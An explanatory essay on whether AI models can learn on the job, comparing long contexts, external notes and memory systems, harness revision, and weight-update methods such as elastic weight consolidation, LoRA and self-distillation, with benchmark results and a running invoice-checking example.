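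The wholesaler would order an invoice checker from a development service. The service would study the old ledgers, ask the clerks about odd payments, train a checker and test it on last year's invoices. When the haulier changed its terms, the service would build a new version. The checker itself would not need to learn if its replacement arrived quickly enough.

A reader's reply to Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes something similar inside an AI company. A large group of agents might notice that customers needed a skill the agents lacked, build practice environments for that skill and update the model. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it could still learn the job sooner. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

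The history of question answering counts against part of Drexler's picture. He expected a wide range of specialised services, but general text models replaced most of the specialised readers and translators because one broadly trained network was better, or at least far more convenient. The practice environments fit his picture better, since developers use them to produce one skill after another, although they put all the skills into the same weights.

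Patel's macrophage example is the hardest case for this approach because of the cost of building a tool for such a small task. If an engineer needs two weeks to build and test a recogniser for one laboratory's slides, the biologist will keep looking at the slides herself. But if a development service can do it overnight from 50 of her past decisions, it won't matter to her whether anything learned the way a person does. Drexler's argument would gain support if such services became cheap and reliable for small, local tasks, with no engineer involved. It would lose support if a general model with a few sentences of instruction kept outperforming purpose-built tools, or if most of a job's value came from connections between its parts. For example, the wholesaler's best clerk spots a false invoice partly because she also answers the telephone and knows that the haulier's lorry broke down on Tuesday.

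Epoch's experiment is relevant to the most ambitious form of the argument, in which the services also invent better ways to build services. In mid-2026 they could not yet do this reliably. An invoice checker, though, needs someone or something to find out how the firm works, not a new training method.

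## Can a model with fixed weights learn a job from its context and notes?

Amodei thinks a model can learn how a firm works mostly by reading. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that broad training and learning within a long context "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses. The model gets general skills from training and the facts of the particular job from its context. In his example, a new engineer may need six months to get to know a company's codebase, but a model can read the code into its context and start work at once. Amodei said that lack of experience at a user's company is not among the main complaints about Anthropic's coding agent.

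Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the codebase is already a written record of past work and few other jobs have one. For jobs without such a record, Amodei expects a capable model to gather the information it needs. To edit Patel's videos, it would look at earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Amodei gave roughly even odds that within one to three years an AI would match a human editor with six months in the job.

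### What a written note leaves out

The main objection to this plan comes from Patel, who compares it to teaching saxophone by giving each new student only the teacher's notes on what earlier students did wrong. Patel thinks much office skill is as hard to put into words as playing the saxophone, and that a text summary of it will be unreliable outside programming.

Patel's comparison is too harsh in two respects. His students have never touched the instrument, whereas a pretrained model is more like an experienced musician who joins a new band and will benefit from a note such as "stay quieter behind the singer". A long context can also hold the attempts themselves, with the listeners' reactions, so the model would resemble one student who remembers every lesson.

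*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, makes the related argument that notes and context supply information about the job, while the developer's next model supplies more ability. New models appear every few months and can inherit the old notes, so a firm may never need to change the weights of its own copy. This works for abilities that many customers want, because the developer has a reason to train them, but not for an ability that only one firm needs.

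In a reply to Patel's essay, Greenblatt questioned how often learning on the job is the obstacle. He thought models failed at most useful work for other reasons, such as confusion or poor planning. But for Patel's podcast tasks, he recommended some fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which would change the weights.

### How much context a job would fill

An office worker deals with very roughly 30,000 tokens of text a day, or about 22,000 words. At that rate, 500 working days, or roughly two years, would come to 15 million tokens. A context window of a million tokens would hold about 33 working days.

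Amodei calls longer contexts an engineering problem, and much of the difficulty is memory. As a transformer reads, it stores the key and value vectors of every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new word. The size of this key-value cache is

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{bytes per number} \times \text{tokens}$$

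where the 2 stands for one key and one value. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each vector and 2 bytes per number. That makes 327,680 bytes per token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, compresses the keys and values of each layer into 576 numbers. With 61 layers, it needs 70,272 bytes per token.

| Context | Working days | Cache for Llama 3.1 70B | Cache for DeepSeek-V3 |
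|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 4 | 42 gigabytes | 9 gigabytes |
| 1 million tokens | 33 | 328 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes |
| 15 million tokens | 500 | 4.9 terabytes | 1.05 terabytes |

Both models accept only 128,000 tokens, so the last two rows show how much memory a longer context would need if they could use one. At 15 million tokens, Llama's cache would be about 35 times the size of its weights. An Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 chips and about 14 terabytes of fast memory, could hold two such contexts for Llama or about a dozen for DeepSeek-V3. With ordinary attention, the chips also have to read the whole cache for every token the model writes. This is a lot of hardware to do one invoice clerk's job, but the cost is likely to fall. DeepSeek-V3's design alone cuts the cache's memory use by almost four fifths compared with Llama's, and Nvidia plans Rubin Ultra racks with about ten times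 the fast memory of a GB200 rack.

The estimate of 30,000 tokens a day is less reliable because it leaves out sound, pictures and the model's own reasoning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical agent that uses 500,000 tokens on a single task. At ten tasks a day, that agent would use 15 million tokens in three days. A long context could therefore hold the text a person deals with in two years, but not everything a busy agent reads and writes.

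### What happens as the context grows

A model must also be able to use the information in its context. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on three ways of using a long text. Recall means finding a fact in the text. State tracking means working out the result of many changes, such as where a ball is after a long series of cup swaps. Pattern learning means predicting a new case from many old ones. In one pattern-learning test, the model reads a chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move in an unfamiliar position.

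Recall hardly changed as the text grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, while state tracking steadily declined. Pattern learning improved at first in some models and then got worse, although more examples should have made the task easier. Scores on these two harder abilities fell by as much as 80 per cent. At 512,000 tokens, commercial models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at recall, but on state-tracking tests with cups, coins and share orders they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing.

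Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code on the state-tracking tests, so those results are weak evidence about an agent that can keep each supplier's balance in a spreadsheet. The decline in pattern learning is more worrying for Amodei's plan, because a model working at a firm has to infer from past cases what its colleagues want. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred the rule from two examples in which the answer matched the last number in the input, and ignored the rest. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

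*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on up to a million tokens and found almost the reverse. GPT-5.2 still scored 98 out of 100 on learning from examples, but its retrieval score fell from 88 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens to 47 at lengths up to a million. The two sets of tests differ in difficulty, which could explain the results. The retrieval task in *ATLAS* requires a model to pick the right item from eight similar ones, while its learning task only requires sorting new cases into known classes. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) supports this explanation. At about 128,000 tokens, leading models did well on several easier tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder.

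Some models cope with length much better than others. When Huang and colleagues extended the range to a million tokens, the average overall score fell by 24.3 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5 per cent. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, as Amodei expects. He told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts because developers trained them on shorter ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) partly supports him, since models with longer training windows did better on longer test texts. But performance tended to level off or fall once the training window reached 15 to 32 times the average length of the test text. Training a model to handle two years of office records may therefore make it worse at handling a one-page letter.

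### Writing notes and finding them again

External memory avoids much of this difficulty by putting only a small part of the record into the context. *Learning on the Job* describes one such system, Spark. Suppose an agent pays the haulier's invoice and a clerk later points out that the fuel surcharge was wrong. After the task, the agent rereads the conversation and the correction, then writes one rule, which is to compare any fuel surcharge the haulier adds with that week's agreed rate. It also writes the question a future agent would probably ask, such as "How do I check a fuel surcharge?", because Spark mainly uses these questions to find rules.

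Spark then rejects harmful or useless entries and merges duplicates. Later it removes outdated rules, reconciles conflicting ones and derives more general rules from groups of similar entries. When the next invoice arrives, the agent searches the memory, and the software places the closest matches in the agent's context. Afterwards the agent reports whether each rule helped, and these reports affect how the rules rank in later searches. The agent can add rules only after a task has ended, so a mistake it makes confidently halfway through doesn't go straight into the memory.

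A search can miss a rule if the agent doesn't realise it needs one. *Prosaic Continual Learning* therefore keeps a set of short notes permanently in the context and puts detailed documentation in files that the agent can open. A note might say where to find the supplier agreements, for example. If half of a million-token window is free for notes and the agent adds 1,000 tokens after each of ten daily tasks, the space lasts

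$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

At 1,000 tokens a day, it would last 500 days. The post's figures are made up, but they show that how long it lasts depends heavily on how briefly the model can write.

Writing good notes is difficult because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself won't know. The fresh copy must also recognise when a note doesn't apply. The post suggests training both skills by reinforcement learning. One copy would finish a task and write notes, and other copies would use them on similar and unrelated tasks. The reward would be the copies' combined score, minus a penalty for long notes. The author hasn't tested this. If it worked, developers could teach a model how to learn on the job before releasing it, which is what the scaling camp needs.

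### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job* tested Spark on 97 banking tasks. In each, an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to make the right changes to a database. The rules are spread over about 700 policy documents, which all three versions of the agent could search. Each version went through the whole set of tasks four times. The first had no memory between attempts. The second was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and the third was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

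| Model | Source of lessons | Success rate over four attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Right-or-wrong verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's finished memory | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
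| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's finished memory | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 successes on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth, while the version without memory stayed about the same. Mistral Large's lessons from corrections were less stable. After succeeding at a task, it succeeded again on the next attempt 65 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent when it had learned from verdicts alone.

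Although each task came up four times, the memory seems to have done more than store the answers. The simulated customer varied what it said, so the agent had to recognise the situation again, and each model also benefited from rules the other had written. But the lessons helped little with different tasks, as the first attempts show. Towards the end of the first round, the memory already contained lessons from most of the other tasks, yet Mistral Large with corrections solved only 9 of the 97 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 compared with 22. The paper attributes the small gains to the benchmark, where each task depends on a rule of its own. Whatever the cause, the agents got better at situations that recurred but showed little sign of a broader skill at banking.

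The conditions were also favourable. The feedback was always correct and listed every correct action, which gives an agent much more to learn from than a clerk who says only "that's not right". The company that makes Spark ran the experiment once per condition.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory helps with new cases. It combined 11 datasets of everyday, legal and academic tasks. A language model played the user and commented on the system's answers to four fifths of the cases, and the researchers tested the system on the rest. They compared three published memory systems, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, with a plain search that stored past conversations unchanged and retrieved the closest matches.

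Memory usually helped, but none of the three systems consistently beat plain search. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model without memory did better than every system with memory. Ai and colleagues blame the way the systems store feedback. They distinguish declarative memory, which holds facts, from procedural memory, which holds how to do a task. Mem0 and MemoryOS treat everything as facts. They store a comment such as "this report buries the main point" as a fact about an old report, when it should change how the system writes the next one. The main tests used a model with only 8 billion weights, and a stronger model might work out how to apply such a comment without help.

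### Five assignments in the same job

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 occupations. In one series, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent identifies the bug fixes the team has missed, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on data, strategies and skill with tools from earlier ones, as well as the user's preferences and the rules of the profession. To move on, the agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 27 items.

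The best of 17 combinations of model and software was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. It passed 42.2 per cent of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each, and 47.7 per cent when it could revise once after feedback. These percentages count every assignment the agent never reached as a failure, so they don't show whether it improved during a series. Dividing the passes at each stage by the number of series that got that far gives a better idea:

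| Assignment | Series that reached it | Series that passed it | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| Second | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| Third | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| Fourth | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| Fifth | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The rates show no clear trend. Later assignments have longer checklists, which could hide some learning, but the series that continue to the end may also be easier. The paper acknowledges that the exam needs a comparison with agents whose memory is reset. Without it, nobody can tell how much the agents' experience contributed. Feedback and a second attempt together raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points, and the second attempt alone may account for part of that gain.

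The choice of software had a larger effect. Six models took the exam in two agent programs. With revision allowed, they completed an average of 28.2 per cent of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8 per cent in OpenClaw. Much of an agent's ability to do a job evidently depends on code and instructions outside the weights, which the agent can change as it works.

### Revising the software around the model

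The software around a model includes its standing instructions, its memory, its tools and the rules for choosing among them. Revising one of these can break something that used to work. For instance, if the wholesaler's agent starts sending every disputed invoice to the manager, it may stop making the small corrections it used to make itself. In *Harness Continual Learning*, Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this harness-level forgetting and propose a way to limit it.

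After each round of feedback, a model proposes a revised version of the software. A separate step tests the new version on current tasks and on a stored set of earlier cases. The system adopts it only if the output is still valid and

$$\Delta \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad D \le B$$

Here Δ is the improvement on the current task, and δ is the smallest improvement worth having. *D* is the number of earlier cases that the old version solved and the new one fails, and *B* is the largest *D* the designer will accept. Suppose a revision raises the number of correct invoices from 15 to 18 out of 20 but fails two earlier cases that the old version solved. If *B* is 1, the system rejects the revision.

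Kang and colleagues tried this with a 9-billion-weight model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model completed 47.1 per cent of tasks with unrevised software and 60.7 per cent with the best competing memory system. With the new method, it completed 61.7 per cent when no losses were allowed and 63.0 per cent when losses were unlimited. Removing the limit therefore changed the final score little, but it raised average forgetting from 2.6 to 10.9 per cent. In separate reading and reasoning tests, allowing a single loss gave the best result, probably because a total ban lets one unlucky case block a useful change.

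A stronger model can also write the revisions. A 4-billion-weight model's accuracy rose to 45.8 per cent when a model with 27 billion weights proposed the changes, and to 35.1 per cent when the small model proposed its own. The small model still did the daily work at about the same speed. A firm could therefore pay for the expensive model only when the job changed. It would also need earlier cases with known answers, which the wholesaler could take from invoices that someone has already checked.

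### The kinds of knowledge that notes can hold

How much of a job a model with fixed weights can learn depends on how much of the knowledge someone can write down, or at least show through examples.

| Knowledge | Example at the wholesaler | Where a fixed model can get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule someone can state | The haulier's surcharge | A short note | The search may miss it, or the note may go out of date |
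| A past event | What the haulier charged in March | Searchable records | Similar entries are easy to confuse |
| A running total | What the firm owes after several credits | A database or spreadsheet | The model makes mistakes if it works from the text alone |
| A taste that examples can show | How the manager words a complaint | Past letters in the context | The model may copy a superficial feature |
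| A judgement nobody can explain | Which invoices look suspicious | Many past decisions in the context | Learning can get worse as the examples multiply |
| A physical or perceptual skill | Telling from a pallet's look that goods are damaged | Training before release, or a purpose-built tool | Notes convey little of it |

Current systems can handle the first three rows if the firm keeps good records and someone corrects the agent's mistakes. Amodei's codebase example falls mostly in these rows, since programmers write down what their software does and can test whether a change works. It is therefore weak evidence about the job of Patel's video editor, which depends more on the fourth and fifth rows.

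Judgements that nobody can explain are the hardest cases to assess. The wholesaler's best clerk may not know why an invoice bothers her, so she can't write a rule for it. A model could look for the pattern in thousands of her past decisions, but the *LEAPS* results suggest that models still do this unreliably. They may improve with better long-context training, and Amodei's plan would then cover much of this knowledge too. Notes will help least with a skill that is both new to the model and specific to the firm, because the clerk can't describe it and the developer has no reason to train the model on it.

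## Can a model's weights be updated in use without losing old skills?

If nobody can write a skill down and the developer has no reason to train the model in it, the wholesaler can still try changing the weights of its own copy by training it on the clerk's past decisions. This might teach the model the skill, but ordinary training on new material tends to damage the other skills held in the same weights.

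### How learning one task erases another

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. It predicts the haulier's surcharge, in per cent, as

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The first input is 1 for every delivery. The second is 1 for deliveries to the northern depot and 0 for all others. Suppose the right surcharge is 1 per cent in the south and 3 per cent in the north, and both weights start at 0.

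Task A consists of southern invoices, for which only the first input is active, so training raises *w*₁ to 1 and leaves *w*₂ at 0. Task B consists of northern invoices, for which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. The network initially predicts 1, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach 2 and 1. The network now gets the north right but predicts 2 per cent for the south instead of 1. Weights of 1 and 2 would have suited both depots, but task B trains only on northern invoices, and any two weights that add up to 3 fit those equally well.

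Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of old skills when a network trains on new material. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two. After a single round of practice at adding two, it could no longer add one. Training on both kinds of problem together didn't cause the loss.

Language models have the same weakness. *Continual Learning in Transition* describes research in which fine-tuning on one set of instructions after another worsened reasoning and reading comprehension. Larger models lost more, at least between 1 and 7 billion weights. Some of the loss occurred because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the old task. Keeping the model's lowest layers fixed largely prevented this.

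### Fast and slow memory in the brain

People forget too, but seldom so abruptly. An influential explanation, described in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, is that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records each event in a form distinct from other events. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common and stores it in overlapping patterns.

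The slow system works much like an artificial network. According to *A complementary systems account of word learning*, such a network can learn new material only if the material is presented many times, mixed with old material. The hippocampus may supply this mixture. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings in which patterns of activity from an animal's recent behaviour recurred at a faster speed while the animal rested or slept.

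A language model's context window and weights roughly correspond to the fast and slow systems, but the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nothing connects them.

The two-system theory is probably too simple. People can pick up a new regularity within minutes, and the hippocampus seems to help with that too. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there isn't enough evidence that the two systems differ in speed or stability. A network of neurons can keep learning for decades, as the brain does, but engineers can't simply copy the brain's design because neuroscientists haven't worked out what it is.

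### Replay and protected weights

The most direct remedy is replay, in which the training program stores old examples and mixes them with the new ones. In the two-weight case, alternating southern and northern invoices leads to the correct weights, 1 and 2. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), the drawback is that the stored material grows with the number of tasks.

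For language models, replay has turned out to need fairly little of the old text. *Continual Learning in Transition* reports a method that let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn new text with almost no loss on the old. The method raises the size of the training steps again and mixes in a small share of the original text. A developer can easily do this, but the wholesaler can't because it doesn't have the original text.

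Kirkpatrick and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted a method that didn't need old examples. They took the idea from mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things, and erasing those connections erases the skill. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes the weights that mattered for task A harder to change. While learning task B, the network minimises

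$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \cdots\right]$$

The first term is the loss on task B. In the brackets, each *w* is one weight, and the matching *a* is its value after task A. *F* estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The formula penalizes moving each weight away from its old value, and the penalty is strongest for the weights most important to task A.

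Southern invoices depend only on *w*₁, so in the example *F* is 1 for *w*₁ and 0 for *w*₂. The spring holds *w*₁ at 1, and *w*₂ is free to rise to 2. With equally stiff springs on both weights (and λ set to 1), the network gets both tasks wrong:

| Training on task B | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | South (correct: 1) | North (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern invoices alone | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Northern and southern invoices mixed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
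| Equal springs on both weights | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network that learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training it never learned to play more than one game at a time, but with the springs it learned several. It also had other help, including a separate store of recent play and a few reserved weights for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method on digit tasks in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and confirmed that it greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows new learning.

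Elastic weight consolidation protects old habits whether or not they are still correct. If the haulier raised its southern surcharge to 2 per cent, the method would resist the change because it would treat *w*₁ as important. A system that learns for years has to forget some things deliberately, and this formula provides no way to choose them.

### Small added weights

Developers can also leave the original weights alone and train a few new ones. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, each large table of weights *W* gets an addition made from two thin tables:

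$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000 weights, 1/128 as many. Removing *B* and *A*, which form the LoRA adapter, restores the original model exactly.

That makes forgetting reversible but doesn't prevent it. While the adapter is active, it can still worsen the model's other skills, and an adapter that learns one task after another can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. A note works for a changed recipe, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes. The wholesaler's needs are closer to a changed recipe, so an adapter might be enough.

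### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the answers it trains on. Suppose a model approves a good invoice with "Pay" 90 per cent of the time and "Approved for payment" 10 per cent of the time, while the firm's clerk always writes "Approved for payment". Fine-tuning on her replies might reverse the two percentages without improving the model's decisions. Training that rewards the right decision in either wording would leave the percentages about the same.

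Researchers measure such a shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the original model and π the retrained one, then for a question *x* with possible answers *y* it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The clerk's wording gives a divergence of 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Unchanged shares give 0.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. Both methods could teach the new task, but fine-tuning on fixed answers lost much more of the model's ability on unrelated tests. The divergence between the trained and original models' outputs on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in language models. For the image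 network, the researchers could also calculate which set of correct labels was closest to its existing outputs, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, which reinforcement learning tends to do because it strengthens answers the model already gives.

But reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the wholesaler has only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use examples and still train on the model's own answers. One model plays two roles. As the student, it sees a question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it also sees an expert's example, and it assigns probabilities to each word the student could have written next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

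$$\min_\theta\; D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

where *c* is the example. (In practice, swapping the two distributions worked better.) The method turns in-context learning into a change of weights, which is the connection that current models lack.

On a test of choosing software tools, the model got 42 per cent right on its own and 100 per cent when it saw the expert's answer to the same request. When it saw the answer, it was also closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model was, with a divergence of 0.68 rather than 1.26. The researchers then trained a model with 7 billion weights on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. It kept all three skills with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as soon as training moved to the next.

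The method also taught the model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which its training text couldn't have covered. The indirect questions below, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required these facts but didn't mention the disasters.

| Method | Answers with every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
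| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

The last row assumes that the search always finds the right article. So weights can nearly match a perfect external memory for facts.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning. Its results depend on how well a model learns from its context, so a model with 3 billion weights did worse with it than with fine-tuning, while a model with 7 billion did better by four points and one with 14 billion by seven. A student sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text, because it had learned from a teacher that did.

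### Where self-distillation fails

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied SDPO, the related method that Epoch AI had asked models to match. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, reported that it balanced learning the new task with keeping old abilities better than GRPO, the common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each problem. That result came from training on a single coding task, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, one after another.

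SDPO learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 33 to 56 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen back to 34 per cent, and its tool-use score was 10 per cent, down from 49 per cent before any training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every category. When the SDPO teacher also moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student at each training step, the model collapsed after the third task, because the teacher had picked up the student's oddities and reinforced them.

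SDPO also moved the model's weights and answers further from the original than GRPO did. This fits the explanation in *RL's Razor* and means that training on a model's own answers helps only if the updates stay small.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, ran 1,200 training runs to find out which choices matter. In most groups of runs, self-distillation kept more of the old abilities than fine-tuning that had learned the same amount. Fine-tuning learned the most on most tasks but lost between 3 and 21 points on general tests. Two of the tasks contradicted what the models had already learned. One used arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written 10, and the other rotated the compass. Training on answers the teacher had written helped on these two tasks, because the student's own answers stayed too close to its old behavior.

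*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why self-distillation can preserve old skills. The teacher's hint changes the prediction only at the step where the student went wrong. In a test of learning algebra and then probability, self-distillation preserved the algebra, while fine-tuning lost some of it. The wholesaler's two-per-cent tolerance refines ordinary bookkeeping, but a private code in which "urgent" means "pay last" would contradict it.

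### Networks with a fast memory of their own

Google researchers have built the fast and slow systems into the network itself. Their Titans design, published at the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that continues to train while the model reads, and the main network stays fixed. For each piece of text, the memory receives a key *k* and tries to produce the matching value *v*. Leaving out a term that carries over earlier updates, its weights *M* change by

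$$M_t = (1-\alpha)\,M_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

If the memory already predicts the value, the last term is zero and the memory stores nothing new. A surprising value causes a large change. The number α controls how quickly old content fades, and η controls the size of the change. The model learns to set both during training, before release.

Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to many update speeds. In its model, Hope, some blocks of weights change often and others rarely. A fast block might update after every page and a slow one after every hundred pages, so a passing detail fades while a lasting pattern has time to reach the slow weights.

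The essay on the continual-learning overhang describes an experiment in which models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in their context. An ordinary model lost the first language when it learned the second, but a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. After fine-tuning, Hope also answered more than 90 per cent of questions about facts scattered through 10 million tokens. Ordinary attention was still better at recalling details from shorter texts.

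All these models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. The researchers also added the many-speed memory to an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights, but GPT-3, from 2020, was more than 20 times that size.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea already existed and that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough". He thought it probably just made the model forget a little less. People still have to prepare neatly organized training data for it, and with several learning systems running at once, it's hard to tell which one caused a mistake. A system that learned as people do would collect its own data and work out for itself what problem it was facing. The language experiment shows more than slower forgetting, since the model had to learn something new. But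 people chose the two languages and presented them in order, so the experiment doesn't address Liu's main complaint. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the method was enough.

### Turning a document into an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) removes most of the training that a new document normally requires. A second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the document and produces a LoRA adapter in a single pass. If θ is the fixed model, *c* the document and *H* the hypernetwork, the adapted model is

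$$\theta_c = \theta + H_\phi(c)$$

Developers do the slow work beforehand, training the hypernetwork on a very large number of documents, each with questions and answers, until a model with the adapter made from a document answers as if that document were in its context. At the wholesaler, the trained hypernetwork could then turn a new supplier agreement into an adapter straight away.

Several papers extend the idea. *Internalizer* (2026) is designed for very large models and shares most of the hypernetwork between them, so moving to a new model takes little compute. *Latent Merger* (2026) handles a firm's many documents by combining the hypernetwork's internal summaries of them and generating one adapter from the result, which works better than adding finished adapters together. *vSFT* (2026) generates adapters from a supervisor's spoken or written corrections while an agent is working.

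These methods leave the original model intact, so they avoid the worst kind of forgetting. Lessons are also easy to correct, because a person can edit the text and regenerate the adapter. But if the lesson has to start as text, a hypernetwork can't replace practice, because it has the same difficulty as a note in capturing the clerk's unexplained suspicion of certain invoices.

### Acquisition, transfer and retention

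Practice is the subject of Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*. Martin Schröder built a system that sets itself exercises, checks the attempts by running them, trains an adapter on the successes and repeats. He measured three things that many studies run together:

| Measure | Comparison between the new version and its predecessor |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Unseen exercises of the kind it has just practised |
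| Transfer | An independent examination that no part of the system can read |
| Retention | Unseen exercises from earlier rounds |

In the first experiment, a model with 4 billion weights wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what they would print. An interpreter ran each program and supplied the right answer. Over four rounds, the model's test score rose from 5.05 to 13.24 per cent. The first round added 5.07 points and the second 1.59, but the gains in the third and fourth were too small to distinguish from chance. Each round trained a new adapter on all the programs collected so far, so the adapter held no earlier training that could be overwritten.

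The second experiment used Vim, a text editor operated with typed commands. Vim can check whether an edit is right but can't supply a solution, so a teacher model with 27 billion weights wrote exercises from the manual and solved most of them. Before training, the small model had never succeeded on a set of 100 hand-written tasks. After one round of the best training, it passed 3.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 62 per cent for the teacher. On easier hand-written exercises, it rose from 15 to 41 per cent. A control model trained on the same solutions, but paired with the wrong requests, passed none of the 100 tasks. So the training taught the small model to connect requests with actions, at least some of the time.

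Schröder then ran three rounds in a row, using exercises that each required several changes to a file. Half of the material in each later round was replay. The first round produced clear acquisition, and later versions scored between 1.2 and 6.1 points higher than their predecessors on the system's own exercises. In first rounds with exercises of this kind, the gain on the independent examination was a tenth to a fifth of the gain on the exercises, compared with 4 per cent or less for easier exercises. If the later rounds followed the same proportion, they would add 0.1 to 1.3 points on the examination, which couldn't reliably detect gains below 2.8. Testing whether the later rounds raised examination scores would take at least 720 tasks instead of 100.

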